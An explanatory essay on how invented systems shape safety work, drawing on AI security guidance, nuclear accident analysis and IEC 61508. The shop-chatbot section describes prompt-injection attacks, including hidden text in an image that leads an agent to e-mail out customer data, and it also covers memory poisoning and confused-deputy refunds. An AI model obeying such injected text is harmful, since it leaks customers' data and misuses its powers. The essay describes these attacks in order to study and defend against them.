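# How fictional and hypothetical systems shape safety standards and threat models

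## Kinds of invented systems and where they enter safety work

Safety rules often concern *invented systems*, which are fictional or hypothetical systems, developers or deployments that people use in safety reasoning. Nuclear engineers work out what would happen if a pipe burst in a reactor that has been designed but not built. Officials who write guidance on artificial intelligence describe an imaginary shop with a chatbot to show how a rule applies. Researchers draft the argument a company might one day make for releasing a model that nobody has trained.

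Safety work uses invented systems because rules have to be ready before harm occurs, and a record of failures builds up only afterwards. But every invented system comes with assumptions about how the system works and who uses it, and those assumptions can outlast the technology they came from. How much that matters depends partly on the document in which the system appears.

### The documents

A *standard* sets out what firms, governments and specialists have agreed a product or an organisation has to do. Anyone claiming to comply must follow its *normative* text, while its *informative* text only explains or illustrates. The European standards body ETSI built its AI security standard, EN 304 223, around 13 principles that run from a system's design to its end of life. ETSI put the illustrations in a separate technical report, *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which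 offers "non-exhaustive scenarios". Invented systems usually appear in informative text like this, which binds nobody. But a reader who is unsure what a requirement means in practice will probably look at the example first, so it can have more influence than its non-binding status suggests.

A *threat model* is a statement of who or what could cause harm, with what access and abilities, and by what route. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats *threat modeling* as a kind of risk assessment that covers both the attack and the defence side of a system. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) contains a short example, in which the things to protect are the correctness of an AI system's output and the integrity of its stored memory. The attacker is an ordinary user who can send many queries but cannot read or write the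 memory directly. This threat model does not cover an employee with the database password, so a defence that works within it may do nothing against her.

Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* defines the wider exercise, *risk assessment*, as identifying, analysing and mitigating potential threats to a system. Analysts often work through *risk scenarios*, which describe the steps leading from a system's ability or failure to a particular harm. AI companies use these scenarios to set *capability thresholds*, the levels of ability at which they have said they will require stronger safeguards.

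A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. A developer usually writes it before a major decision, someone independent reviews it, and a board or regulator then decides. The argument starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and it has to address the outcome, not just list the good practices followed.

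Of these documents, only incident reports have to describe a real system. An *incident* is a recorded event in which a system caused harm, and a *near miss* is a recorded event in which a system could have caused harm but did not.

### Five kinds of invention

Fictional systems are the least constrained kind, because novelists and screenwriters invent them to entertain and no reviewer checks whether they would work. They enter safety work when an official or engineer uses an image from a film to explain a concern. The story then helps set the scope of that work, because it affects which failures people think are worth discussing.

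Philosophers and researchers write thought experiments mostly to test a claim or a method. They strip a system down to a few assumptions and ask what follows. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips has a goal, a great deal of power and almost nothing else. It has no supplier, operating system or budget, so it is hard to check against any actual product. The lack of detail also makes it less likely to become outdated.

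To analyze a postulated accident, engineers and regulators specify a failure, such as a broken pipe, and calculate whether the plant could handle it. The best-known form is the *design basis accident*, which a plant must be built to withstand. It sets the scope of the analysis and later helps justify the decision to license the plant.

An *example system* is an invented system that a standard or guidance document uses to show how a rule applies. The UK government commissioned Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos, to write the guide to its voluntary AI security code, and he built it around four scenarios. One is a "Chatbot App", with versions for a large enterprise, a small retailer, a hospital and a local council. The others are a fraud detector, a provider of large models and an organisation working with an openly available model. ETSI's guide also uses the company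 and hospital chatbots, and NCSC Ireland's *Secure AI Adoption 2026* (2026) describes a government department building a public-facing chatbot for a citizen information service.

The last kind is the hypothetical developer or deployment, which researchers invent to test a method and companies invent to justify a decision about a future release. Buhl and colleagues fill in their four components for a made-up model with a trillion parameters. Anyone with a free online account can use the model, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff. This is a *safety-case sketch*, a safety case written for a hypothetical system to show what a real one might look like. Readers can see where the evidence would have to go, but Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a case built this way would be sound.

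Problems tend to start when an invented system written for one purpose is used for another. Sotiropoulos wrote his chatbot to illustrate provisions, and he states that the examples are not exhaustive. A company with a similar product could still copy the hazards listed beside the chatbot and consider no others. The illustration would then determine the scope of the company's safety work, even though nobody had decided that it should.

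### From a chatbot to an agent

A customer-service chatbot on a furniture shop's website is a small invented example of the same type. One language model answers one customer at a time, following a page of instructions from the shop. It has no tools and keeps nothing after the conversation ends. In the analyst's threat model, the attacker is a customer who can reach the system only through the chat box.

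For hazards, the analyst could start from the 2026 list for language-model applications by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit security foundation. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives all ten entries. These are the ones that matter most for the shop:

| Hazard | At the shop | Usual safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A customer types text that overrides the shop's instructions, and the chatbot offers a sofa for one pound | Filters on questions and answers |
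| Disclosure of sensitive information or hidden instructions | The chatbot repeats supplier prices that someone left in its instructions | Keeping secrets out of the instructions |
| Misinformation | The chatbot makes up a returns policy and a customer relies on it | Approved answers; a notice to check with staff |
| Unbounded consumption | Someone sends thousands of long questions and runs up the bill | A limit on each user's requests |
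| Supply chain weakness or poisoning | The supplier's model arrives with a flaw that someone planted in training | Checks on the supplier |

Excessive agency, third on OWASP's list, covers damaging actions that follow from unexpected or manipulated model output. It hardly applies to this chatbot, which takes no actions. Most of the harm can occur only if a person acts on an answer. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* between chatbots, which often cause harm when people act on their output, and agentic systems, which can cause it directly.

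Now the shop gives the model tools to open attachments, look up orders, issue refunds and send e-mail. A customer sends a photograph of a broken table with a line of tiny text in the corner, and the model treats that text as an instruction and e-mails out a list of other customers' addresses. The instruction doesn't come through the chat box, and the filter on answers finds nothing because the reply is a polite apology. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes this class of attack, in which the model's choice of tools changes while its final answer stays harmless.

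Checking the tools one at a time would not have helped much. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a file reader and an e-mail sender that are each harmless alone but together can send data out of the company. The book's rule of thumb is that the exposed surface grows with the product of the additions. Simple counting also shows that combinations grow faster than the number of tools. Ten tools need ten separate checks, but there are 90 ways for one tool to feed another, without counting longer chains.

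The next feature is memory, so that returning customers don't have to repeat themselves. Until now, an injected instruction affected only one session, so closing the window was a safeguard, though nobody had needed to write it down. Once the system has memory, text that an attacker plants can alter what a different customer gets days later, and notes about one household can turn up in a conversation with another.

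Finally, the shop connects the system to a stock agent, a payments agent, and the courier company's agent. The payments agent issues a refund because the request came from the customer-service agent, which was authorized to request refunds. Nobody checks whether the customer was entitled to the refund. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which an outsider gets a program to use its legitimate powers on their behalf. A forged message from the courier's side could have the same effect, and one agent's error can spread to the others.

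Asking a member of staff to approve each action becomes a weaker safeguard as the chain of actions grows. Nguyen and colleagues describe an approval button labelled "Schedule follow-up emails" that triggers five tool calls, including a query over 50,000 customer records. When several agents are involved, there may be no single screen that shows the whole sequence.

The shop's system has become an *agent*, an AI model that carries out tasks over many steps by using tools, with little human input. Definitions vary. Staufer and colleagues require autonomy, the pursuit of complex goals, direct effects on the environment, and enough generality to take on new tasks. The shop's system would probably not meet the last requirement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the word *scaffolding* for the tools and the code that joins them to the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global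 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the ability to act as the important difference between agents and earlier generative models.

Agent use has grown quickly. At organisations outside OpenAI, the share of active ChatGPT and Codex users who used Codex, the company's agent product, rose from just above zero in August 2025 to around 17%, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (June 2026). Codex accounted for 63% of those organisations' output tokens, the fragments of text that models produce. The second figure overstates how much people use agents, because a long task generates far more text than a chat, but on either measure the plain chatbot no longer represents how people use these models.

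Safety documents have also changed, but less evenly. In December 2025, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announced a separate list of risks for agents, with a named case attached to six of its ten entries. Only four of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined came with agent-specific safety evaluations. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* separates generative AI, single agents and groups of agents, much like the stages of the shop example. The project page is now titled NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, after an executive order changed the government's vocabulary. By October 2026, it offered a draft outline for predictive AI only.

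### Architecture and anchoring

The shop could have used the same model throughout, but its *architecture* changed, meaning the way its model, tools, memory, permissions and links to other systems were arranged. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) divides a single agent in a similar way, and adds the design patterns that structure its reasoning and the guardrails that constrain it. A list of hazards therefore applies to a particular architecture, and putting a newer model's name into an old example does not bring the example up to date.

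*Anchoring* is staying too close to a starting number, example or picture when judging a different case. An analyst who starts with the chatbot and then adds tools may well keep picturing the attacker as the customer at the chat box, and never think of the photograph. Nguyen and colleagues believe something like this has happened across the field. In their account, most existing security frameworks assume predictable control flow, clear trust boundaries, no memory between runs and recognisable hostile inputs, and none of these assumptions holds for groups of agents. They scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats, and the best reached 65.3%. This is probably an average mark on their three-point scale rather than a share of threats handled, because they also report that no framework covers most of any one category. A generative model drafted the threats, and a single certified professional did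 the initial review. Their argument about assumptions is stronger than the score, but it doesn't show that anchoring caused the mismatch between the frameworks and groups of agents.

In OWASP's 2026 results, practitioners ranked misinformation lower than it would rank by incident data. Invicti, a security vendor, attributes the gap to anchoring, saying that teams still judge misinformation by how people used language models in the past. That may be right, but the gap could have other causes.

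Invented systems could tie safety work to old designs, as the shop chatbot suggests. But the shop's agent is also invented, and people could describe it without waiting for anyone to lose their data. The risk may depend more on whether people revise the systems they invent than on whether they use them.

The other question is when recorded incidents should outweigh scenarios, and OWASP's list is an awkward case. For the 2026 edition, OWASP (2026) tested its experts' ranking against thousands of real incidents. The ranking and the incident record agreed on excessive agency. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection came first in the ranking but would have missed the top ten by raw incident counts. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database.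 This is plausible, but the same reasoning could defend almost any favoured scenario that has no recorded incidents, so somebody has to decide how long to accept it.

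## Postulated accidents and the accident record in nuclear regulation

The first nuclear regulators had hardly any accidents to learn from, unlike OWASP, which could check its experts' ranking against thousands of incidents. They couldn't wait for more, because one bad accident might kill thousands of people, so they invented accidents and required designers to protect reactors against them. The industry has since accumulated more than 15,000 *reactor-years* (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), which is enough to compare the invented accidents with real ones.

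### Designing against a credible accident

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1974. As an early safety rule, its advisers proposed an empty zone around each reactor, with a radius in miles of 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, applies this rule to a 250-megawatt reactor at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state, which gives a radius of five miles. Zones of this size extended past the borders of even that isolated site.

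The design basis accident, which engineers originally called the maximum credible accident, remained in use. The designer lists events that could credibly start an accident, such as a loss of outside electricity or a major break in the cooling circuit. The Atomic Energy Commission excluded events it considered possible but not credible, such as a meteor strike. The designer then assumes that one of the listed events happens and that one piece of active safety equipment also fails. Using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, the designer calculates whether the fuel stays cool enough and how much radiation would reach the site boundary. If the plant fails the test, the designer adds pumps, power supplies or barriers until it passes.

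Any accident worse than the postulated ones counts as not credible, including one in which several safety systems fail together and the core melts. Nourbakhsh notes in *Dealing with Beyond-Design-Basis Accidents in Nuclear Safety Decisions* that US regulators historically set only a few direct requirements, such as emergency planning, for these accidents. They assumed that several layers of protection, known as *defence in depth*, made a core melt too unlikely to need more requirements.

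Robert Budnitz, a physicist and former nuclear regulator whom Bartel quotes, says that a design basis accident "is not an accident at all" but the event that starts one, and a plant that meets the rule should stop it there. The rule therefore depends on the word "credible", which stands in for a probability. Nobody could calculate such a probability in the 1950s, but according to Nourbakhsh, people have since taken "credible" to mean more than about one chance in a million (10⁻⁶) per year.

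### The search for a probability

In 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory's report WASH-740 estimated the consequences of a postulated accident in which a reactor suddenly lost coolant and both the emergency cooling and the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, failed. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, gives the result as 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. The AEC polled experts on the probability and arrived at about 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, while admitting that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. Bartel adds that some of the experts refused to answer because giving a number would suggest that the probability could be determined.

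Opponents of nuclear power used the estimate of 3,400 deaths effectively. In 1964 a congressional committee asked for an update, hoping that newer safety systems would lower the figure. Instead, the worst case rose to perhaps 45,000 deaths, because the new reactors were larger and held more radioactive material.

The AEC tried to put this in context with better probabilities. Using a small amount of operating data, a contractor put the upper limit at one major accident per 500 years of reactor operation. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 reactors could have two major accidents a year. A second estimate, which combined failure data with judgement, put the probability between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per year. The higher figure is equivalent to one accident in 100 million years of reactor operation. The AEC's regulatory staff considered the estimates useless, and the agency did not release the update until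 1973, when the threat of a lawsuit forced it to.

In 1966 reviewers realised that a molten core in one of the new, larger reactors might break through the containment. Until then, regulators could say that the containment would hold in every case. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that regulators then had to argue that a severe accident was possible but very improbable.

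General Electric (GE) wanted regulators to rely on highly redundant emergency cooling and relax the containment rules in return. The AEC refused to go that far, but it softened its containment requirement and relied more on the cooling systems. GE also complained that the design basis accidents overlooked small mishaps that could grow into serious ones, and events in the next decade showed that it was right.

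GE's own numbers were much less convincing. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, asked what would happen if a reactor failed to shut down during a routine disturbance, such as the loss of its water supply. Disturbances happened about once a year at each plant, and he estimated that shutdown systems failed about once in 1,000 attempts. With 1,000 reactors, one could have this accident every year. GE put the odds at 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, or about one in 400 trillion. The AEC's staff put the failure rate of the shutdown system at about 10⁻³, which is roughly 400 billion times higher.

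Much of that gap probably came from different assumptions about whether failures were independent. Epler had allowed for common-cause failures, in which one fire or manufacturing defect disables several supposedly separate parts at once. A defect of this kind had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC technical adviser, told his superiors that GE was using "fake probabilities".

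During this dispute, the staff wrote down an informal goal of 10⁻⁶ for all major accidents together and 10⁻⁷ for any single type. Checking whether a plant met this goal would have taken generations of operation.

In Britain, F. R. Farmer objected to the sharp line between credible and incredible accidents. In 1967 he proposed judging accidents across the whole spectrum by their probability and consequences. The *Farmer curve* shows the highest probability a designer may allow for a release of radioactive iodine of a given size, with larger releases required to be less likely. Farmer also bent the curve downwards for the largest releases, because he believed the public minded one large accident more than many small ones. The curve removed the need to classify any accident as incredible, but using it required estimates of the probabilities.

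### Fault trees and event trees

The tools for estimating the likelihood of an accident came largely from the missile programme, where Bell Labs developed fault trees in 1962. A small calculation for an invented plant shows how they work. The plant loses outside electricity about once in ten years and then relies on two diesel generators. If neither starts, a steam-driven pump can still cool the core.

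A *fault tree* works backwards from a failure to its causes. Suppose a plant has two diesel generators, and each won't start if its battery is flat or its fuel valve sticks. Each fault occurs in one of every 100 attempts to start. Either fault is enough to stop a diesel, so its probability of failing is about 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The plant loses all power only if both diesels fail, so the probability of that is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004.

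An *event tree* starts with an initial failure and branches wherever a safety system can either work or fail. Outside power fails 0.1 times a year. The probability that neither diesel then starts is 0.0004, and the probability that the steam pump also fails is 0.05. Core damage occurs only on the path where all of these fail, so its frequency is 0.1 × 0.0004 × 0.05 = 0.000002 per year, or once in 500,000 years.

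Multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. If one diesel failure in ten has a cause that disables both machines, such as a technician making the same mistake on each, the chance of losing both rises to about 0.0023. A once-in-10,000-years flood that disables everything at once would add to the risk.

| Assumption | Core damage per year | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
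| All failures independent | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Once in 500,000 years |
| One diesel failure in ten disables both | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | Once in 86,000 years |
| The same, plus the flood | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | Once in 9,000 years |

The equipment is identical in all three rows. The estimate changes more than fiftyfold because the analyst thought of two more things that could go wrong, and the flood contributes about nine-tenths of the final figure.

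*Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju 2014) gives real examples of the problem with assuming that failures are independent. In 1966 GE calculated an accident frequency of one in a million per year by assuming that each of three major subsystems failed once in 100 years and multiplying the three rates. Fukushima Daiichi had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had a one in ten chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the probability of 12 failing in the same year would be about 10⁻¹¹. The 2011 tsunami disabled 12 at once. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) identifies a related assumption in these studies, that the event that starts an accident is independent of the state of the plant's protections at the time.

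### WASH-1400 and Three Mile Island

In 1972 the AEC asked Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to apply these methods to real plants. Hanauer, who recruited him, asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The agency's leaders mostly wanted a study that would supersede WASH-740. One commissioner, James Ramey, resisted any estimate of casualties, saying he was against the study if it showed even one death. He gave way in May 1973, after Rasmussen offered a rough estimate of 10⁻⁶ for a core melt with serious health effects. That estimate was based mostly on judgement, because the team had done little of the fault-tree work.

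Almost 60 experts worked on WASH-1400, which was released in draft in August 1974 and in final form in 1975. WASH-1400 estimated the probability of a core melt at about one in 17,000 per reactor-year, far higher than the one in a million that regulators had in mind. It also estimated that most such accidents would do less harm than WASH-740 had suggested. It attributed most of the risk to small leaks, human error and common-cause failures. The large pipe break, the best known of the design basis accidents, contributed less to the risk than people had thought.

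The report was poorly received, partly because its executive summary set these uncertain estimates beside well-measured risks such as plane crashes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation from the AEC, appointed a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis. The panel praised the method but found that the report understated the uncertainty of its estimates and dealt poorly with fires, earthquakes and human error. The study also covered only two reactors. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

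Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a pump failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to let out pressure, as designed, but then stuck open. The control panel indicated that it had closed. As coolant drained through the valve, the operators misread their instruments and turned off pumps they needed, and part of the core melted.

WASH-1400 had not described this sequence. It analysed a reactor from a different manufacturer and contained no case of operators shutting down the pumps because they had misread a meter. However, it correctly identified small leaks as a likely way to damage a core, and it correctly predicted that the containment would keep most of the radioactive material in.

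The scenario had been in print for more than four years, but it took the accident to get regulators to act on much of it. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history on the agency's blog, describes probabilistic assessment as dead for two months and then revived. The NRC and the industry began studying human error in detail, and inquiries called for a systematic review of operating experience. In 1988 the NRC issued a rule on the complete loss of alternating-current power, another sequence identified in WASH-1400. Since 1995 its policy has been to use probabilities alongside design basis accidents, which are still the core of the rules.

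### Predicted and observed core damage

Rasmussen's study, WASH-1400, gave later researchers a prediction to test. The usual measure is *core-damage frequency*, the expected number of core-damage accidents per reactor-year. *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) lists 5 × 10⁻⁵ for WASH-1400 (one accident per 20,000 reactor-years), 8.9 × 10⁻⁵ for a 1990 NRC study of five plants (about one per 11,000), and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for a 2008 industry estimate (one per 50,000).

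The accident record looks worse, although researchers count accidents differently. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, count only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three reactors that melted at Fukushima. Raju adds smaller meltdowns at commercial plants in France and East Germany. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque count any core melt, with or without a radioactive release, but treat Fukushima as one accident.

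| Count | Accidents | Reactor-years | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheatley and colleagues | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Raju | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,906 |
| Raju, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,541 |
| Escobar Rangel and Lévêque | 10 | 14,500 | 1 in 1,450 |

The observed accident rate is about four to 35 times the predicted rate, depending on which prediction and which count are compared. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) similarly compares three to five accidents with the roughly one that even a cautious prediction of 10⁻⁴ would give. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that statistical studies have "almost universally" found that the industry's method underestimates the risk.

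The strength of this evidence depends partly on how Fukushima is counted. At WASH-1400's rate, 15,000 reactor-years should produce 0.75 accidents on average. If accidents were independent, the chance of five or more would be about one in 1,000. But one tsunami caused three of the five, all at Fukushima. Counting Fukushima once leaves three accidents, and the chance of three or more is about one in 25, which still counts against the prediction but doesn't refute it. WASH-1400 also studied two American reactors and made no claim about Chernobyl.

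Raju examines much lower figures. Manufacturers have quoted core-damage frequencies of 7 × 10⁻⁷, 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁷ for three newer designs, and he calculates that the accident record rules out a true rate of 10⁻⁷ or less with near certainty. Because the reactors that melted were older designs, he also allowed for safety improving exponentially over time, and still found the figures almost impossible to reconcile with the record. This is good evidence against the industry's method of calculating such figures, but weaker evidence about any particular new design, which might be much safer than its predecessors without being as safe as its manufacturer claims.

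The estimated accident rate depends more on whether one assumes safety has improved than on how one counts accidents, because most of the meltdowns came early in the industry's history. Assuming a constant rate, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque estimate about one accident in 1,500 reactor-years for 2011, and Fukushima raises that estimate by only 8%. If they let the rate fall over time, the estimate drops to about one in 31,000, close to the predictions, but Fukushima more than triples it. In their preferred model, which gives recent years more weight, Fukushima raises the estimated risk tenfold. Ten meltdowns are too few to show which of these estimates is right.

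### Scoring near misses

The tsunami that led to the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi also flooded the neighbouring Daini plant. One of Daini's four outside power lines survived, and the operators kept control. Daini came close to a meltdown, but it would not appear in a count of meltdowns.

The NRC's accident sequence precursor programme tries to recover this kind of information. A *precursor* is a real event that could have led to core damage if more had gone wrong, so it is a near miss with a number attached. The Lewis panel had asked for such analyses in 1978, and the NRC set up the programme after Three Mile Island. Analysts take what actually happened, enter it into a model of the plant as a fact, and calculate the chance that the remaining defences would have failed:

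*Conditional core damage probability = P(core damage | the event that occurred)*

Suppose the invented plant loses outside power and one diesel doesn't start. The other diesel starts, and nothing further happens. Core damage would have required the second diesel and the steam pump to fail as well, so its conditional probability is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. If one diesel failure in ten disables both diesels, that probability rises to about 0.006, because the first failure makes the second more likely.

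When equipment is broken but isn't needed during that time, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. If one of the invented plant's diesels were broken for a month without anyone noticing, the increase would be about 8 × 10⁻⁶, assuming failures are independent. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a fault like this counts as a precursor at 10⁻⁶ or above, and any event at 10⁻³ or above is a significant precursor.

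One of the significant precursors happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio on 24 September 1977. A false signal closed a valve that supplied water to a steam generator. The relief valve on the reactor's cooling circuit lifted nine times and then stuck open. The NRC gives the event a conditional probability of 10⁻³. Eighteen months later a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and that time the core melted.

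A precursor programme might not have prevented the accident. The sticking valve at Davis-Besse scored 10⁻³, which is only just significant, and other events of the period scored far higher. In 1975 an engineer looking for air leaks with a candle started a fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama that burned through safety-system cables, and the NRC puts that event at 0.4. An analyst who ranked events by score in 1978 would have put the sticking valve far down the list. The description of what happened at Davis-Besse was probably more useful than the score.

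Precursors can also be combined to estimate the frequency of core damage without waiting for meltdowns. Wheatley and colleagues add up the conditional probabilities of all the precursors in a period and divide by the reactor-years. For US plants, the estimate falls about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, which they attribute to the changes that followed the accident. Their recent figure is below 10⁻⁴, in line with current predictions. The industry's method may therefore have been badly wrong about the reactors of the 1970s and roughly right about American ones today, although they warn that their estimate may miss rare, extreme events.

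The scores depend on invented accidents because they come from the same kind of plant model that produces the predictions, so both leave out any accident path that nobody has thought of. Real events expose some of these gaps. Wheatley and colleagues report that the NRC's models had not captured 30% of the US precursors between 2000 and 2010.

Reviewing plant events for accident precursors is now fairly routine. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) covers a year in which plants filed 165 event reports. Analysts examined 24 of these closely, and the final list had ten precursors. There were 74 precursors over the decade to 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk.

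### Fantasy documents and conservative rules

The sociologist Lee Clarke doubts that organisations can plan at all for some disasters. *Mission Improbable* (Clarke, 1999) is about people who "must plan for massive disaster but have no experience" of one. Clarke calls the plans they produce *fantasy documents*. Guillén (2001), reviewing the book, explains that planners treat the unknown disaster as a larger version of one they know. Electricity companies regularly deal with storms and floods, so they base their evacuation plans for a nuclear accident on their plans for those. A plan for somewhere as crowded as Long Island then has to assume that hundreds of thousands of people can get out in time, and that emergency workers will stay at their posts instead of going home to their families. Such plans present an uncertainty that nobody can estimate as an acceptable risk.

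Guillén finds Clarke undecided in the book about whether these plans do harm. In places Clarke suggests that they change nothing, and elsewhere that they make organisations less vigilant. Guillén suspects that the second is correct but wanted better support for it. Clarke also describes disasters that realistic plans made less severe, and he doesn't claim that all planning is useless.

Parts of the nuclear story fit his charge well. In the 1960s an industry association dismissed research into extreme accidents on the grounds that a major meltdown "would not be permitted to occur". The AEC left the worst accidents out of its environmental reports on the basis of a judgement that their probability was 10⁻⁸. WASH-1400 fits the charge only partly. The AEC commissioned it largely to reassure the public, which is the purpose of a fantasy document, and its summary did read like one. But its analysis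 contradicted the AEC. Because WASH-1400 had to state each failure path and its probability, the total could turn out to be one the AEC did not want, and outsiders could dispute every step.

A different defence of the design basis accident is that it works as a pass-or-fail test even if it predicts nothing. An inspector can check the result without trusting a probability, which was a considerable advantage when the available probabilities differed by a factor of 400 billion. The pessimistic assumptions also leave a margin that can help in accidents nobody listed. At Three Mile Island, the containment held almost all the radioactive material even though the operators overrode the emergency cooling. If the AEC had accepted GE's bargain in full, later plants would have relied more heavily on that cooling. In a 1999 letter that Nourbakhsh quotes, the NRC's safety advisers wrote that defence in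 depth is still useful where modern analysis is missing or poor.

The margin is limited, though, because a plant that can survive the largest accident can't necessarily survive a smaller one. When a large pipe breaks, the pressure in the reactor drops, and automatic systems can flood the core with low-pressure pumps. A small leak leaves the pressure too high for those pumps, so the plant needs different pumps and operators who understand what is happening. Before WASH-1400, Bartel writes, much of the safety effort went into large breaks. The choice of postulated accident had determined where people looked for problems, which is what critics of invented systems worry about.

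Fukushima exposed another weakness of designing plants for postulated accidents, which is that a real event can be larger than the design allows for. Afterwards, one NRC task force recommended explicit requirements for accidents beyond the design basis. Another proposed a new category for them, between the accidents a plant must withstand and those its design may leave out. According to Bartel, the NRC had taken no policy action by 2016 to adopt the wider framework behind that proposal.

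## Example systems in standards and official guidance

When US regulators made the large pipe break a postulated accident, every reactor designer had to account for it. An example system in a standard usually lacks that authority because it appears in informative text. It could still become a working rule in four steps: a committee prints it, users copy it, assessors come to expect it, and anyone who does something different has to explain why. There is good evidence of copying in industrial safety, but much less evidence for the last two steps.

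### The risk graph in IEC 61508

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure gets too high. Users of the standard must decide how reliable each system needs to be and express this as a *safety integrity level* (SIL) from 1 to 4. A SIL 2 system that acts only in emergencies may fail between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 times it is needed, and each higher level is ten times stricter.

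Part 5 of the standard offers several example methods for choosing the level. One is the *risk graph*, a decision tree with four questions. In a late draft of the first edition, IEC (1997) illustrated it with a version from the machinery sector:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| How bad would the accident be? | Minor injury; serious permanent injury or one death; several deaths; very many deaths |
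| How often are people in the danger zone? | Rarely to fairly often; frequently or permanently |
| Could they avoid the harm? | Under certain conditions; almost impossible |
| How likely is the event without the safety system? | Very slight; slight; relatively high |

Suppose a metal press could kill its operator, who stands beside it all day and would have almost no chance of getting clear. The graph gives SIL 3 if the probability of the accident is "relatively high", SIL 2 if it is "slight", and SIL 1 if it is "very slight". The choice of adjective changes the permitted failure rate by a factor of ten or a hundred, but the example gives no number for any of the adjectives.

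The example also leaves out environmental harm and property damage, and IEC told users to develop other categories for these. More importantly, it contains no figure for how much risk is tolerable. IEC labelled the drawing as an illustration of general principles only. *What Factors Should I Take Into Account When Planning*, a support page from the automation company Omron, reproduces a blunter IEC warning from 2005 that the example figures "are not definitive" and that using them won't necessarily make a particular application safe enough.

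The user has to *calibrate* the graph instead. Where an industry normally calculates its risks, this means assigning numbers to the answers, setting a target for tolerable risk, and checking that the levels the graph produces keep the remaining risk at or below the target. The current edition, IEC (2010), includes an example calibration, which is helpful but is also one more example that users might copy.

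*Common Misunderstandings About the Practical Application of IEC 61508* (Pearce, Catmur and Stevens, 2004) reported that some firms went straight to the standard's examples in their written procedures, apparently without choosing a risk target. The paper didn't count how many firms did this. It illustrated the problem with a furnace whose tubes could burst and kill someone. To meet the same risk target for the whole site, the furnace might need a SIL 1 system on a plant with three potentially fatal hazards, but SIL 3 on a plant with 100. A firm that copied the graph without calibrating it would probably give both furnaces the same level, because the graph's four questions concern only the furnace.

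### Copied numbers after Buncefield

Better evidence of copying comes from an accident investigation. In December 2005 a petrol tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England overflowed, and the vapour exploded. Companies with similar tanks then sent studies of how they prevented overfilling to Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The studies used *layers of protection analysis*, which multiplies the frequency of a starting event by the probability that each safeguard fails, much like the event trees in nuclear safety.

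*A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 of the studies for HSE. The most common problem was that companies had taken numbers from tables in BS EN 61511, the process-industry version of the standard, without sufficient justification. The tables offer only suggested ranges, and the right value for human error can vary widely from site to site.

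One company assumed that an operator would fail to close a valve 0.04 times a year. It used the same figure for sending fuel down the wrong pipe and for miscalculating the free space in a tank, because it had taken all three from a single table entry for human error that releases material. For the tank gauge, it assumed 0.1 dangerous failures a year. It appears to have estimated its own equipment's performance using the standard's limit on how reliable a company may claim an ordinary control system to be.

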